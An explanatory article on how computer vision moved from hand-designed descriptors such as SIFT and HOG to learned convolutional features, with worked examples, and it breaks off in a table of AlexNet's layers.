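# From SIFT to learned features: how computer vision replaced hand-designed descriptors, and what the change shows about designed structure

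## Features, pipelines and training: the background

Computer vision is the field of computer science concerned with getting information from images, such as naming the object in a photograph, finding the pedestrians in a street scene, or working out where a camera stood. A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value for each pixel, or three for a colour picture. Most vision programs first use this grid to compute features, which are numbers or lists of numbers that later steps use in place of the raw pixels.

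Until about 2012, people designed most of these features by hand. The best known is SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), David Lowe's method for finding distinctive points in an image and describing the patch around each one. Researchers wrote the formula for such a feature, tuned a few settings and then kept it fixed. Over roughly the next two years, most recognition research moved to convolutional neural networks, whose features depend on weights set by training on labelled examples. It is hard to say how much human design this change removed, because people also design convolutional networks carefully.

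### Why raw pixels compare badly

The simplest way to compare two pictures is to subtract them pixel by pixel and add up the sizes of the differences. By this measure, a picture can be closer to an empty picture than to a shifted or brightened copy of itself. For example, a picture one pixel high and six pixels wide might be black except for one bright dot: 0 0 9 0 0 0. Moving the dot one place to the right gives 0 0 0 9 0 0, and the total difference is 18, because two pixels now differ by 9 each. Brightening the original by adding 3 to each of the six pixels also gives a difference of 18. A completely black picture differs from the original by only 9.

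A very simple feature fixes this by subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and keeping only the largest result. This gives 9 for the original, the shifted copy and the brightened copy, and 0 for the black picture. The feature is invariant to shifting and brightening, meaning that its value stays the same when the input changes in those ways. It also discards a lot of information, so it cannot distinguish one dot from two.

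Recognition needs features that ignore changes such as pose but keep the small differences that separate one kind of object from another. The review *Deep Learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) illustrates this with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Pixel by pixel, two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very little in common, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds may be nearly identical.

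LeCun's 2010 lecture slides, *Can Robots Learn to See?*, compare the error rates of classifiers using raw pixels with those of convolutional networks. The test used photographs of 50 toys in five categories (animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars), taken from many angles and under six kinds of lighting. The methods were trained on half the toys in each category and tested on the other half. A nearest-neighbour method, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, had an error rate of 18.4% on raw pixels. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, reduced this to 11.6%, so a better classifier can remove some of the error without separate features. A convolutional network reached 5.8%. The difference was much larger on a harder version of the test with varying positions, brightness and backgrounds, where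 a support vector machine had an error rate of 43.3% and a convolutional network 7.8%.

### The two-stage system

For decades the usual remedy was to build a fixed feature extractor followed by a trainable classifier, which *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes as the standard system. Designers put most of their effort and their knowledge of the task into the extractor. The classifier was general-purpose, and often it just multiplied each feature by a weight, added up the results and compared the sum with a threshold. Accuracy therefore depended largely on whether the designers had found suitable features, and they had to search again for each new problem.

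*Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) describes a program that contains all the parts of a recognition pipeline. The program first thinned every pen stroke to a skeleton, because the width of a stroke carries no information about the digit. It then compared 49 templates, each 7 by 7 pixels, with every position in the image. One template responded only to the right-hand end of a roughly horizontal stroke, and another responded to horizontal strokes. The program merged the results into 18 maps and recorded each map on a coarse grid of 3 by 5 cells, because the rough position of a stroke end is enough to recognise a digit. The classifier therefore received 270 numbers. When Denker and colleagues gave three different classifiers the raw bitmaps instead, each made at least five times as many errors. This comparison measures the effect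 of all the preparation, including the thinning, so it does not show how much the templates contributed on their own.

By the 2000s SIFT and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients, a descriptor computed on a dense grid) had replaced such templates, and "two-stage" had become a simplification. LeCun's 2013 slides, *Computer Perception With Deep Learning*, show the mainstream object recogniser of 2006 to 2012 with three stages. The first computed fixed features such as SIFT. The second summarised them with a method fitted to data without using labels. This was often k-means clustering, which groups similar descriptors so that the number in each group can represent the whole image. Only the third stage, the classifier, used the labels. Some parameters in the second stage were therefore learned from data, but a wrong answer on a training image could change only the classifier.

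LeCun also draws a system in which every stage is trainable. It takes in pixels and outputs labels, and training adjusts all the stages together. Researchers call this end-to-end training.

An ordinary neural network can in principle do the job, but its structure is poorly suited to images. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer has its own weight for every pixel, so a layer of a hundred units on a small image of a few hundred pixels already has tens of thousands of weights. The network also has no built-in tolerance of shifts. As LeCun and colleagues point out in the 1998 paper, it would have to learn much the same stroke detector again for each place where the stroke might appear, which would take a very large number of examples. It also ignores the layout of the image, so reordering the pixels in the same way in every picture would not affect the outcome of training.

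### Convolution and pooling

Convolution deals with both problems. It takes a small grid of weights, called a filter, and lays it over every position in the image in turn. At each position it multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. If W is the filter and X the image, the output at row i and column j is

A(i, j) = Σ W(k, l) · X(i + k, j + l),

where the sum runs over the cells of the filter. (Strictly, mathematicians flip the filter before they call this a convolution. Most network software skips the flip, since training can find the flipped weights just as well.) The grid of outputs is a feature map. It records how strongly the pattern in the filter is present at each place.

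A two-by-two filter with −1 in both left-hand cells and +1 in both right-hand cells detects vertical edges from dark to bright. Suppose an image has three identical rows with pixel values 0 9 9 9 9, so that a dark strip meets a bright area. At the first position, the filter covers a column of zeros and a column of nines, and the sum is −0 + 9 − 0 + 9 = 18. At the next position, it covers only nines, and the sum is −9 + 9 − 9 + 9 = 0.

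Next, pooling divides the feature map into small blocks and keeps one number for each, either the average or the largest value. In the example, the feature map has two identical rows of four numbers, so pooling over two-by-two blocks leaves two numbers.

| Image (each row) | Feature map (each row) | After pooling by the largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 9 9 9 9 | 18 0 0 0 | 18 0 |
| Brightened by 3: 3 12 12 12 12 | 18 0 0 0 | 18 0 |
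| Edge moved one pixel: 0 0 9 9 9 | 0 18 0 0 | 18 0 |
| Edge moved two pixels: 0 0 0 9 9 | 0 0 18 0 | 0 18 |

Brightening has no effect here because this filter's weights add up to zero, which is not true of all convolution filters. When the edge moves, the response in the feature map moves with it and otherwise stays the same. Pooling then removes the effect of a one-pixel shift, but not of a two-pixel shift. Convolutional networks extend this limited tolerance by repeating convolution and pooling, with a simple non-linear step between them, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Later filters work on the feature maps of earlier ones, so they cover larger areas of the original image.

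Because a layer applies the same filters at every position, it needs few weights. The first layer of LeNet-5, the digit-reading network in the 1998 paper, has 122,304 connections but only 156 trainable numbers. Its six filters each have 25 weights and one added constant.

### Backpropagation and discriminative training

The filter above came with its weights already chosen, but the weights in a convolutional network usually start as random numbers, and training has to find useful ones. The program runs a labelled image through the network to get a score for each category. It then computes the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the right answer.

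Backpropagation is the method for finding out how each weight contributed to that loss. It applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. Suppose that a tiny increase in some first-layer weight raises the layer's output by three times as much, and that a tiny increase in this output raises the loss by twice as much. The weight then affects the loss at a rate of 3 × 2 = 6. Since raising the weight makes matters worse, the program lowers it by a small fraction of 6. The general rule is

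new weight = old weight − step size × rate at which the loss changes with the weight.

A shared filter weight acts at many positions, so its rate is the sum of its effects at all of them. The program repeats the correction over many small batches of images until the average loss stops falling. Researchers then measure the error on a test set of images that they kept out of training.

Discriminative training means setting a system's parameters by reducing its errors on labelled examples, whatever the system or procedure. The support vector machine at the end of a SIFT pipeline was trained this way, but k-means was not, because it groups descriptors by similarity without using labels. SIFT pipelines and convolutional networks therefore both learn from labels, but the pipelines use them only to train the classifier, while convolutional networks use them to train every layer, including the first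 filters.

### Three things that "hand-crafted" can mean

People who call a vision system hand-crafted may mean that its designers chose its numbers, its layout or its geometry. Training can determine one of these while the others remain as designed.

Numerical values set by hand are the clearest case. In their 1988 digit reader, Denker and colleagues chose which cells of a template should be on and which off. A year later, an overlapping group at the same laboratory replaced those constants with trained weights. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues gave their network size-normalised images, without thinning the strokes or extracting features first, and trained every layer by backpropagation. To reach a 1% error rate on the digits it accepted, the 1988 reader had to reject 14% of digits as unreadable, while the trained network had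 to reject 9% of handwritten digits. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the later work used a larger collection and chose its rejection thresholds on the test set, but training had at least matched careful manual work on the same kind of mail.

Hand-chosen architecture sets how a network's parameters are arranged, including how large the filters are, which units share weights, where pooling happens, and which maps feed into which. Le Cun and colleagues designed much of this themselves, and they describe their network as "highly constrained and specifically designed for the task". Its 98,442 connections shared only 2,578 independent parameters. The layout was not wholly manual, since they reached it by pruning a network with four times as many free parameters.

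*Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) describes SIFT and HOG as a bank of edge filters followed by a non-linear step and pooling, the same sequence as one stage of a convolutional network. By this description, they differ from convolutional networks less in layout than in where the filter values come from and how many stages follow. Convolutional networks can also contain hand-set values. In LeNet-5, the target pattern for each character was a stylised drawing of it, 7 cells by 12, which the designers chose by hand and at first kept fixed.

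Hand-written equations about the world are a third kind of designed structure. For example, a pinhole camera projects a point that lies a distance X to the side and Z ahead onto the image at x = f · X / Z, where f is the distance from the pinhole to the image. If f is 50 millimetres, a lamp post 2 metres to the right and 10 metres ahead appears 10 millimetres from the centre. The formula follows from light travelling in straight lines, not from how well it scored on a set of photographs. It is true whether or not a program uses it, whereas a filter value can be better or worse for a purpose and an architecture can make training easier or harder. Lazebnik, in the lecture slides *Computer vision*, puts the high point of such geometry in the 1990s. Her examples include the fundamental matrix, which confines the match for a point in one photograph to a single line in another, and bundle adjustment,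 which shifts the estimated cameras and 3D points together until the predicted image points are as close as possible to the observed ones.

### Timeline

The dates up to 2010 follow Lazebnik's slides, apart from the first ImageNet competition.

- **1980:** Fukushima, in *Neocognitron*, describes a layered network with shared connections, which learns its features without labels and tolerates shifts in position.
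- **1986:** Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams publish their account of backpropagation in neural networks.
- **1989:** LeCun and colleagues train convolutional networks on handwritten digits.
- **1998:** LeCun and colleagues publish LeNet-5.
- **1999:** Lowe publishes the first version of SIFT.
- **2004:** Lowe publishes the full account of SIFT.
- **2005:** Dalal and Triggs publish HOG.
- **2010:** Felzenszwalb and colleagues publish their deformable part models for object detection. The first ImageNet competition takes place.
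- **2012:** Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, win the ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a convolutional network.
- **2017:** Vaswani and colleagues publish the transformer, a network originally for translating text.
- **2020:** Dosovitskiy and colleagues release the vision transformer, which applies that design to patches of an image.

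## SIFT: how a hand-designed descriptor works

David Lowe designed SIFT to recognise particular objects, such as a toy train half hidden behind other toys, by matching small patches between photographs. He presented the first version in *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features* (1999). He revised most of the steps in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004), which describes the version people usually mean by SIFT. The 2004 version finds distinctive points, discards the unreliable ones, gives each remaining point a direction, and summarises the patch around it in 128 numbers.

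### Finding points at every scale

Earlier methods looked for corners at a single scale. If the photographer stepped back, the corners they found were different ones, and there was nothing to match. SIFT therefore searches the image at many levels of blur. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and its width σ sets how far the average reaches. Writing L(x, y, σ) for the blurred image, SIFT computes the difference between two neighbouring levels:

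D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ),

where k is a fixed ratio slightly above 1. D is large where the image contains a blob of about the size of the blur.

A white disc of radius r on a black background shows why this helps. After blurring, the brightness at its centre is 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²), so D at the centre depends only on the ratio of r to σ. With SIFT's value of k, about 1.26, the response is strongest at σ ≈ 0.63r. For a disc with a radius of 10 pixels, the response peaks at a blur of about 6.3 pixels. Photographed from half the distance, the same disc has a radius of 20 pixels, and the peak moves to about 12.6. The blur level at the peak therefore measures the size of the blob, and SIFT uses it to set the size of the patch it describes.

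The program cannot try every σ, so it takes three steps for each doubling of the blur. After each doubling, it drops every second row and column to save computation. It then compares each value of D with its 26 neighbours, eight at the same blur level and nine at each adjacent level, and keeps the point if its value is the largest or the smallest. A 500 by 500 pixel photograph typically yields about 2,000 usable points.

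Many of these candidates are too faint to find again reliably. SIFT fits a quadratic function around each one to locate the peak more precisely, and discards the point if the absolute value of D at that peak is below 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

Points on a straight edge are a different problem, because a little noise can slide them along it. At such a point D curves sharply across the edge and hardly at all along it. If the two curvatures are α and β, SIFT keeps the point only if

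(α + β)² / αβ < (10 + 1)² / 10 = 12.1,

which is equivalent to requiring that the larger curvature be less than ten times the smaller. Curvatures of 4 and 2 give 36/8 = 4.5, and the point stays. Curvatures of 20 and 1 give 441/20, or about 22, and it goes. In Lowe's example picture the search found 832 candidates, of which 729 passed the contrast test and 536 passed both.

### Giving each point a direction

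SIFT handles rotated photographs by measuring everything relative to a direction taken from the patch. At each pixel near the point, it computes the gradient, which has a length (how fast the brightness changes) and a direction (which way it rises). It sorts the directions into a histogram of 36 bins, each 10 degrees wide, giving more weight to gradients that are longer or closer to the point. It then uses the tallest peak as the point's direction.

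Some patches have two or more strong directions, and a small change in the image could change which one is strongest. Where another peak reaches 80% of the tallest, SIFT creates an extra point at the same place with that direction. Only about 15% of points have more than one direction, but Lowe found that they contribute significantly to stable matching.

### From a patch to 128 numbers

SIFT then takes 16 by 16 gradient samples around the point, rotated to match the point's orientation, and divides them into a 4 by 4 grid of cells. In each cell, it adds up the gradients in a histogram of eight directions, 45 degrees apart. The 16 cells have eight numbers each, which gives a descriptor of 128 numbers.

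A gradient can move by up to four samples and still count in the same cell, so the descriptor tolerates small distortions. Lowe took this idea from a model of complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at one angle even when its position varies. He cites computer simulations by Edelman, Intrator and Poggio in which matching the gradients of 3D objects directly gave 35% correct recognition after a 20-degree turn, while the complex-cell model gave 94%.

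SIFT splits each gradient between neighbouring bins so that a small change in its angle doesn't cause a sudden jump in the descriptor. For example, a gradient of length 3 at 15 degrees lies a third of the way from the 0-degree bin to the 45-degree bin, so it adds 2 to the first and 1 to the second. SIFT also splits each gradient between neighbouring cells in the same way.

Finally, SIFT scales the 128 numbers so that their squares add up to 1, lowers any number above 0.2 to 0.2, and rescales them the same way. If all 128 numbers were equal, each would be about 0.09, so the cap affects only unusually strong gradients. Lowe added the cap because a moving light changes the strength of gradients on a solid object more than their directions.

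### Why a change of brightness cancels out

Suppose that every pixel changes from I to aI + b, where a is positive. This covers a change of contrast (a) and a uniform brightening (b). The weights of the blur add up to 1, so the blurred image changes in the same way, from L to aL + b. A gradient comes from differences between pixels, and for any two of them

(aL₁ + b) − (aL₂ + b) = a(L₁ − L₂).

The b has gone. Every gradient is now a times as long, but its direction is the same, because the horizontal and vertical differences have grown by the same factor. The list of 128 sums, v, therefore becomes av. Normalising gives

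av / ‖av‖ = av / (a‖v‖) = v / ‖v‖,

and the a has gone as well. With a list of just two numbers, 3 and 4, the length is 5 and the normalised values are 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the contrast and adding any constant gives 6 and 8, a length of 10, and again 0.6 and 0.8. The cap and the second normalisation receive the same input as before, so the final descriptor is identical.

This result is exact for the descriptor but not for the whole of SIFT. SIFT searches for points using D, which is unaffected by b but scales with a. If the contrast halves, a point's D of 0.04 falls to 0.02, which is below the 0.03 threshold, so SIFT discards the point. Real cameras also round pixel values and clip them at black and white.

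### Other changes in the image

SIFT's tolerance of rotation and changes in size is approximate. In continuous mathematics, turning or enlarging the picture would leave the descriptor unchanged, but the program works with a pixel grid and a limited number of blur levels. Even shifting the picture by one pixel can change the descriptor, because the shift becomes half a pixel once the program has halved the image's resolution.

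Lowe measured the losses for the 1999 version on 20 images with about 15,000 points. His figures cover the search for points and the assignment of directions, which both happen before descriptors are compared.

| Change to the image | Points found again at the right place and scale | Also with the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast multiplied by 1.2 | 89.0% | 86.6% |
| Brightness lowered by 0.2 | 88.5% | 85.9% |
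| Rotation by 20 degrees | 85.4% | 81.0% |
| Reduction to 0.7 of the size | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| Stretch by 1.2 in one direction | 83.5% | 76.1% |
| Stretch by 1.5 in one direction | 77.7% | 65.0% |

Rotating or shrinking the image loses only a few more points than changing its brightness. Stretching it loses more, because SIFT has no step that estimates a stretch and undoes it. A change of viewpoint stretches a flat surface in roughly this way, and SIFT can tolerate this only as far as its cells allow gradients to shift position. In the 2004 tests, SIFT still correctly matched more than half the points on a flat surface tilted by 50 degrees. For solid objects, recognition was reliable only up to about 30 degrees. Csurka, Dance and Humenberger point out in *From handcrafted to deep local features* (2018) that most local features allow only for rotation and scale, although two views of a scene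 usually differ by a more general projective change.

SIFT lacks other kinds of invariance altogether. It uses only brightness, so it cannot detect a colour difference between two equally bright areas. It can match two photographs of the same dog's collar, but it does not represent categories, so nothing in its design makes the descriptors of two different dogs' ears similar. Recognition systems had to handle this variation within a category in later stages of the pipeline, such as Fisher vectors and the classifier.

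### Deciding whether two points match

To match a point, SIFT finds the stored descriptor with the smallest Euclidean distance from the point's own descriptor. There is always a nearest one, even if the point comes from background clutter and has no true match. Rejecting all matches above a fixed distance works poorly, because some descriptors are much more distinctive than others.

Lowe's ratio test divides a descriptor's distance to its nearest match by its distance to the nearest descriptor from a different object. SIFT rejects the match if this ratio is above 0.8. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.50, the ratio is 0.6 and SIFT accepts the match. If they are 0.45 and 0.50, the ratio is 0.9 and SIFT rejects it, because the second descriptor is almost as close as the first. With the 0.8 limit, the test removed 90% of the false matches and less than 5% of the correct ones.

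Lowe's recogniser then looks for at least three matches that agree on an object's position, size and rotation. It fits a geometric transformation with six unknowns to them. Each match gives two equations, so three are enough to solve for the unknowns.

### How much data went into the design

Parts of SIFT's design have a mathematical justification. Taking differences between pixels cancels any constant added to their brightness, and normalising the descriptor cancels any factor that multiplies the brightness. Koenderink and Lindeberg had also shown that, under reasonable assumptions, only Gaussian blur is suitable for comparing scales. But these arguments do not determine how many cells or directions a descriptor should have, and Lowe settled most such questions by experiment.

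Lowe used 32 images, including outdoor scenes, faces, aerial photographs and industrial pictures. A program rotated, resized and stretched them, changed their brightness and added noise. Because the changes were known, the program could calculate where every point should reappear. This gave Lowe correct answers for tens of thousands of points without labelling any by hand.

| Setting | Value | Basis for the choice in the 2004 paper |
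|---|---|---|
| Blur levels per doubling | 3 | Best repeatability among 1 to 8 levels |
| Blur at the start of each doubling | σ = 1.6 | Near-best repeatability; more blur cost more time |
| Minimum size of D | 0.03 | No comparison given |
| Limit on the ratio of curvatures | 10 | No comparison given |
| Cells and directions | 4 × 4 × 8 | Best matching among grids 1 to 5 cells wide, with 4, 8 or 16 directions |
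| Cap on descriptor values | 0.2 | Tests on solid objects under different lighting |
| Limit in the ratio test | 0.8 | Distance ratios of correct and false matches |

Lowe tested the grid under deliberately hard conditions. He tilted the surfaces by 50 degrees, added 4% noise, and counted how often a point was matched correctly among 40,000 candidates. A single histogram for the whole patch did very badly. Results improved up to 4 by 4 cells with eight directions. More detail than that could make matching worse, because the descriptor became more sensitive to distortion.

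Lowe chose SIFT's settings by a process close to discriminative training. He tried settings on examples with known answers and kept those that made fewer errors, adjusting them by hand rather than by backpropagation. The main difference is that SIFT has only about a dozen settings, far fewer than even the first layer of LeNet-5. Lowe reported most of his results on the same 32 images that he used for tuning, which would be a serious flaw in evaluating a large network. With so few settings, SIFT had less room to fit the peculiarities of those images, and Lowe found that the type of image made almost no difference to the results.

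Testing also changed the descriptor's layout. The 1999 version had 160 numbers taken from two scales, and the 2004 version had 128 taken from one. Lowe ended the 2004 paper by predicting that future systems would combine "both prior and learned features", depending on how much training data each class of object had.

### HOG, the dense relative

HOG, which Dalal and Triggs designed to detect people, applies the same kind of histogram to a whole image window. It covers the window with a regular grid of small cells, often 8 pixels wide, and makes a histogram of gradient directions in each, without searching for distinctive points or rotating patches to a common direction. It then normalises the histograms in overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 cells, so that a shadow across part of the window has only a local effect, and joins the results into one long list.

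Leaving out the rotation step makes sense for detecting pedestrians, since most are upright and whether an edge is vertical or horizontal helps identify them. Deformable part models later used a variant of HOG with 18 directions.

### SIFT and HOG as fixed convolutional networks

LeCun and colleagues had observed that SIFT and HOG follow the same sequence as one stage of a convolutional network. Mahendran and Vedaldi spell out the correspondence in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), using a construction from their earlier *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). The construction applies to HOG and to dense SIFT, which computes the descriptor on a regular grid instead of searching for points.

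The first layer consists of oriented filters. One 3 by 3 filter subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right, and another does the same for the pixels above and below. Weighted sums of these two filters give one filter for each of SIFT's eight directions, and each filter's output is the component of the gradient along its direction.

The next layer has to sort gradients into bins. An ordinary network would replace negative outputs with zero, but this is not selective enough. If a gradient of length 10 points exactly to the right, the filter for that direction gives 10, but its two neighbours at 45 degrees each give 7.07. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore subtract a share of the gradient's length first:

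h = max(0, response − 0.707 × length of the gradient).

Now the rightward filter gives 2.93 and all the others give 0. For a gradient halfway between two directions, the filters for those directions each give 2.17, so the two bins share it equally. This only approximates SIFT's rule. If we rescale the outputs so that the rightward gradient gives 10, the halfway gradient gives 7.4 in each bin, where SIFT would put 5.

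The remaining steps need little adaptation. Adding up gradients within a cell is pooling, which a filter with fixed weights can do. Normalising a block is a special case of a normalisation layer that AlexNet also used. The cap can be computed with standard operations too, because min(x, 0.2) equals 0.2 − max(0, 0.2 − x), which uses only sums and the usual step of replacing negative numbers with zero.

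Ordinary network parts thus closely approximate SIFT, apart from the term with the gradient's length. By adding a few special parts, Mahendran and Vedaldi built networks whose output was numerically indistinguishable from that of standard SIFT and HOG software. This let them backpropagate through the descriptors to the pixels and so search for images with a given descriptor. Lowe fixed the filter weights in SIFT, but backpropagation could also run to them, so they could be trained.

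However, SIFT is equivalent only to a shallow network, whose filters Mahendran and Vedaldi note are much sparser and simpler than learned ones. A learned filter in a later layer combines many feature maps at once, and SIFT has no comparable filter.

### Keeping the structure and learning the filters

If SIFT and HOG are networks with fixed weights, an obvious experiment is to keep the layout and learn the weights. Lan, Yu and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Local Handcrafted Features Are Convolutional Neural Networks*, starting from a leading hand-designed system for recognising actions in video. The system follows points through 15 frames and describes the small volume of video around each track, using HOG for appearance and similar histograms for motion. It then summarises the descriptors as Fisher vectors and passes these to a linear classifier.

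Lan and colleagues kept the tracks, the Fisher vectors and the classifier, but replaced the fixed filters with ones learned without labels from 200,000 tracks. They combined principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, with a related method that looks for groups of filters that are rarely active together.

They tested the result on HMDB51, a collection of 6,766 clips from films and YouTube showing 51 kinds of action. Accuracy with the appearance descriptor alone rose from 42.0% with HOG to 52.4% with the learned version. On a second collection, UCF101, it rose from 72.4% to 80.0%.

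The gain must come from the descriptor, because the tracks, the encoding and the classifier stayed the same. Lan and colleagues did not train the filters on labels or use end-to-end training, so neither can explain the gain. They conclude that learned descriptors can greatly improve a hand-designed pipeline "with the same structure".

Lan and colleagues' own figures make this doubtful, because they changed more than the filter values. HOG sums its responses over neighbouring frames, whereas the best learned descriptor took in a stack of frames together and learned how to combine them. When they learned filters for single frames and kept the summing over time, accuracy on HMDB51 was only 44.3%. That accounts for 2.3 points of the 10.4-percentage-point gain, and the other 8.1 appeared only after they changed how the descriptor combined frames. On UCF101, the corresponding gains were 1.1 and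 6.5 points. Even the smaller gains don't measure the effect of the filters alone, since the new descriptor also used a different non-linear step.

For motion, the opposite structure, with summing over time, worked better. The motion descriptor used optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames, which is much less consistent over time than the pixels. Learned filters with summing over time reached 59.5% on HMDB51, against 52.4% for the best hand-designed motion descriptor. Without the summing, they reached 46.2%, below both hand-designed descriptors they were meant to replace.

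## ImageNet, 2010 to 2012: Fisher vectors against AlexNet

SIFT can match two photographs of the same toy, but recognising any weasel as a weasel is a different problem. From 2010, the main public test of this kind of recognition was the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest in naming the object in a photograph. The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed descriptors. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network, beat the best system that used such descriptors by about ten percentage points.

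### The contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, count 14,192,122 images in 21,841 categories. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words. They searched the web for pictures of each category and had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, check the results.

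The contest used 1,000 of these categories, such as geysers and ladles. In 2012 the organisers supplied 1,281,167 training images, 732 to 1,300 per category, and tested the entries on 100,000 others. A system could make five guesses per image, because a photograph may also show objects that nobody has labelled. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which all five guesses are wrong; random guessing would give 99.5%.

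A team from NEC, the University of Illinois and Rutgers won the 2010 ImageNet challenge with an error of 28.2%. Its system used SIFT together with local binary patterns, which describe texture by recording which neighbours of a pixel are brighter than the pixel. Xerox's European research centre came second with 33.6%, using Fisher vectors. A system using Fisher vectors won in 2011 with about 26%, and most of the 2012 entries used them too.

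### The Fisher vector pipeline

Oxford's 2012 entry is a good example of these systems because the team called its own classifier conventional. The description below combines the abstract on the ImageNet (2012) results page with the team's slides, Simonyan, Aytar and colleagues (2012), *OXFORD_VGG @ ILSVRC 2012*.

The program first computed dense SIFT descriptors at several scales, along with a colour descriptor for each patch. A common version of the colour descriptor divides the patch into 16 cells and records the mean and variance of three colour channels in each, which gives 96 numbers.

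An image yields thousands of descriptors, but a linear classifier needs a single list of fixed length. The older solution, the bag of visual words, counts how many descriptors fall into each cluster. A Fisher vector also records how the descriptors in each cluster differ from typical ones. The model of typical descriptors is a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clusters with a mean μ and a spread σ for each entry of the descriptor. The program fits this mixture to training images without using their labels. For every cluster and every entry, it then computes two numbers:

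mean part = 1/(T√w) · Σ γ (x − μ)/σ

spread part = 1/(T√(2w)) · Σ γ [(x − μ)²/σ² − 1]

The sums are over the image's T descriptors. Here x is the entry's value in one descriptor, γ is how strongly that descriptor belongs to the cluster, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the cluster's share of the mixture.

Suppose there is one cluster, with μ = 5 and σ = 2, and each descriptor is a single number. One image has the descriptors 7 and 7, and another has 5 and 9. A bag of visual words records a count of 2 for both. The mean part of the Fisher vector is also the same for both, because (1 + 1)/2 and (0 + 2)/2 both equal 1. But the spread part is 0 for the first image and 0.71 for the second, so their Fisher vectors differ.

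A Fisher vector has 2 × K × D entries, where K is the number of clusters and D is the descriptor length. Oxford used 1,024 clusters and reported about 135,000 entries for each type of descriptor, but did not state D. Sánchez and Perronnin (2011), in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, had used principal component analysis to reduce both SIFT and colour descriptors to 64 numbers. Oxford also appended the patch's x and y position to each descriptor. If it had first made the same reduction, D was 66 and each vector had 2 × 1,024 × 66 = 135,168 entries, which matches the reported figure. Joining the SIFT and colour vectors would then give 270,336 entries.

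Vectors of this size were worth using only because the contest had so many classes. When Sánchez and Perronnin increased the number of clusters from 16 to 256, accuracy rose only from 97.5% to 98.2% on 10 classes, but from 32.7% to 46.2% on 1,000 classes.

At four bytes per entry, Oxford's vectors for the training set would fill about 1.4 terabytes, so the team compressed them with product quantisation, which Sánchez and Perronnin had applied to Fisher vectors the year before. This method cuts each vector into short runs, of eight numbers for example, and replaces each run with the index of the most similar run in a table of 256. Eight numbers then take up one byte instead of 32. Sánchez and Perronnin tested the compression on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of about 10,000 photographs showing 20 classes of object. Mean average precision, which reaches 100% when a system ranks every image of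 a class above all the others, fell from 58.3% to 57.3%.

Finally, Oxford trained 1,000 linear support vector machines, each to separate one category from the rest. As in earlier pipelines, this was the only step of the basic classifier that used the labels. Each machine had one weight for every entry of the vector, for a total of about 270 million, more than four times as many as AlexNet had.

Oxford's classifier had an error of 27.3%. The University of Tokyo's team, ISI, combined Fisher vectors of four types of descriptor and came second in the contest with 26.2%. A joint entry from Xerox and the French institute INRIA used vectors with about a million dimensions and reached 27.1%. Because neither more descriptors nor longer vectors helped much, Simonyan and colleagues concluded in their slides that there was "Saturation of FV-based approaches".

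### Searching for a dog's eyes and nose

The 2012 contest also included a task to classify dogs into 120 breeds, with a box already drawn around each dog. On this task, a team from the University of Jena took manual design unusually far. They reasoned that a dog's body changes shape too much to provide reliable parts, but its head does not. They had no training images with the heads marked, so they could not train a standard head detector. Instead, they used a Hough transform, in which each edge pixel votes for the centres of all the circles it might lie on. They then searched for three circles that formed a triangle, as two eyes and a nose would.

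The program computed an extra set of SIFT descriptors from the head region. It also removed the background and used local binary patterns to distinguish kinds of fur. In the abstract on ImageNet's results page, the team says the search for heads found a large fraction of them but failed when the fur was dark, the light was bad or the head was outside the picture.

Jena's mean average precision was 24.6%. ISI won with 32.3%, and the Xerox and INRIA team reached 31.0%. Both teams used Fisher vectors and described no step specific to dogs. Jena summarised its descriptors with simpler histograms, which may account for its lower score, so the results don't show that its head search was useless. Only these three teams entered, and none used a convolutional network.

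### AlexNet, layer by layer

AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its input is the colour values of a 224 by 224 pixel image, minus the average training image. In the table, the last number in a filter's size is the number of feature maps it covers. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is the number of filters multiplied by the filter size, for example 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 in layer 1.

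| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,848 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,200 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,552 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,368 |
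| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

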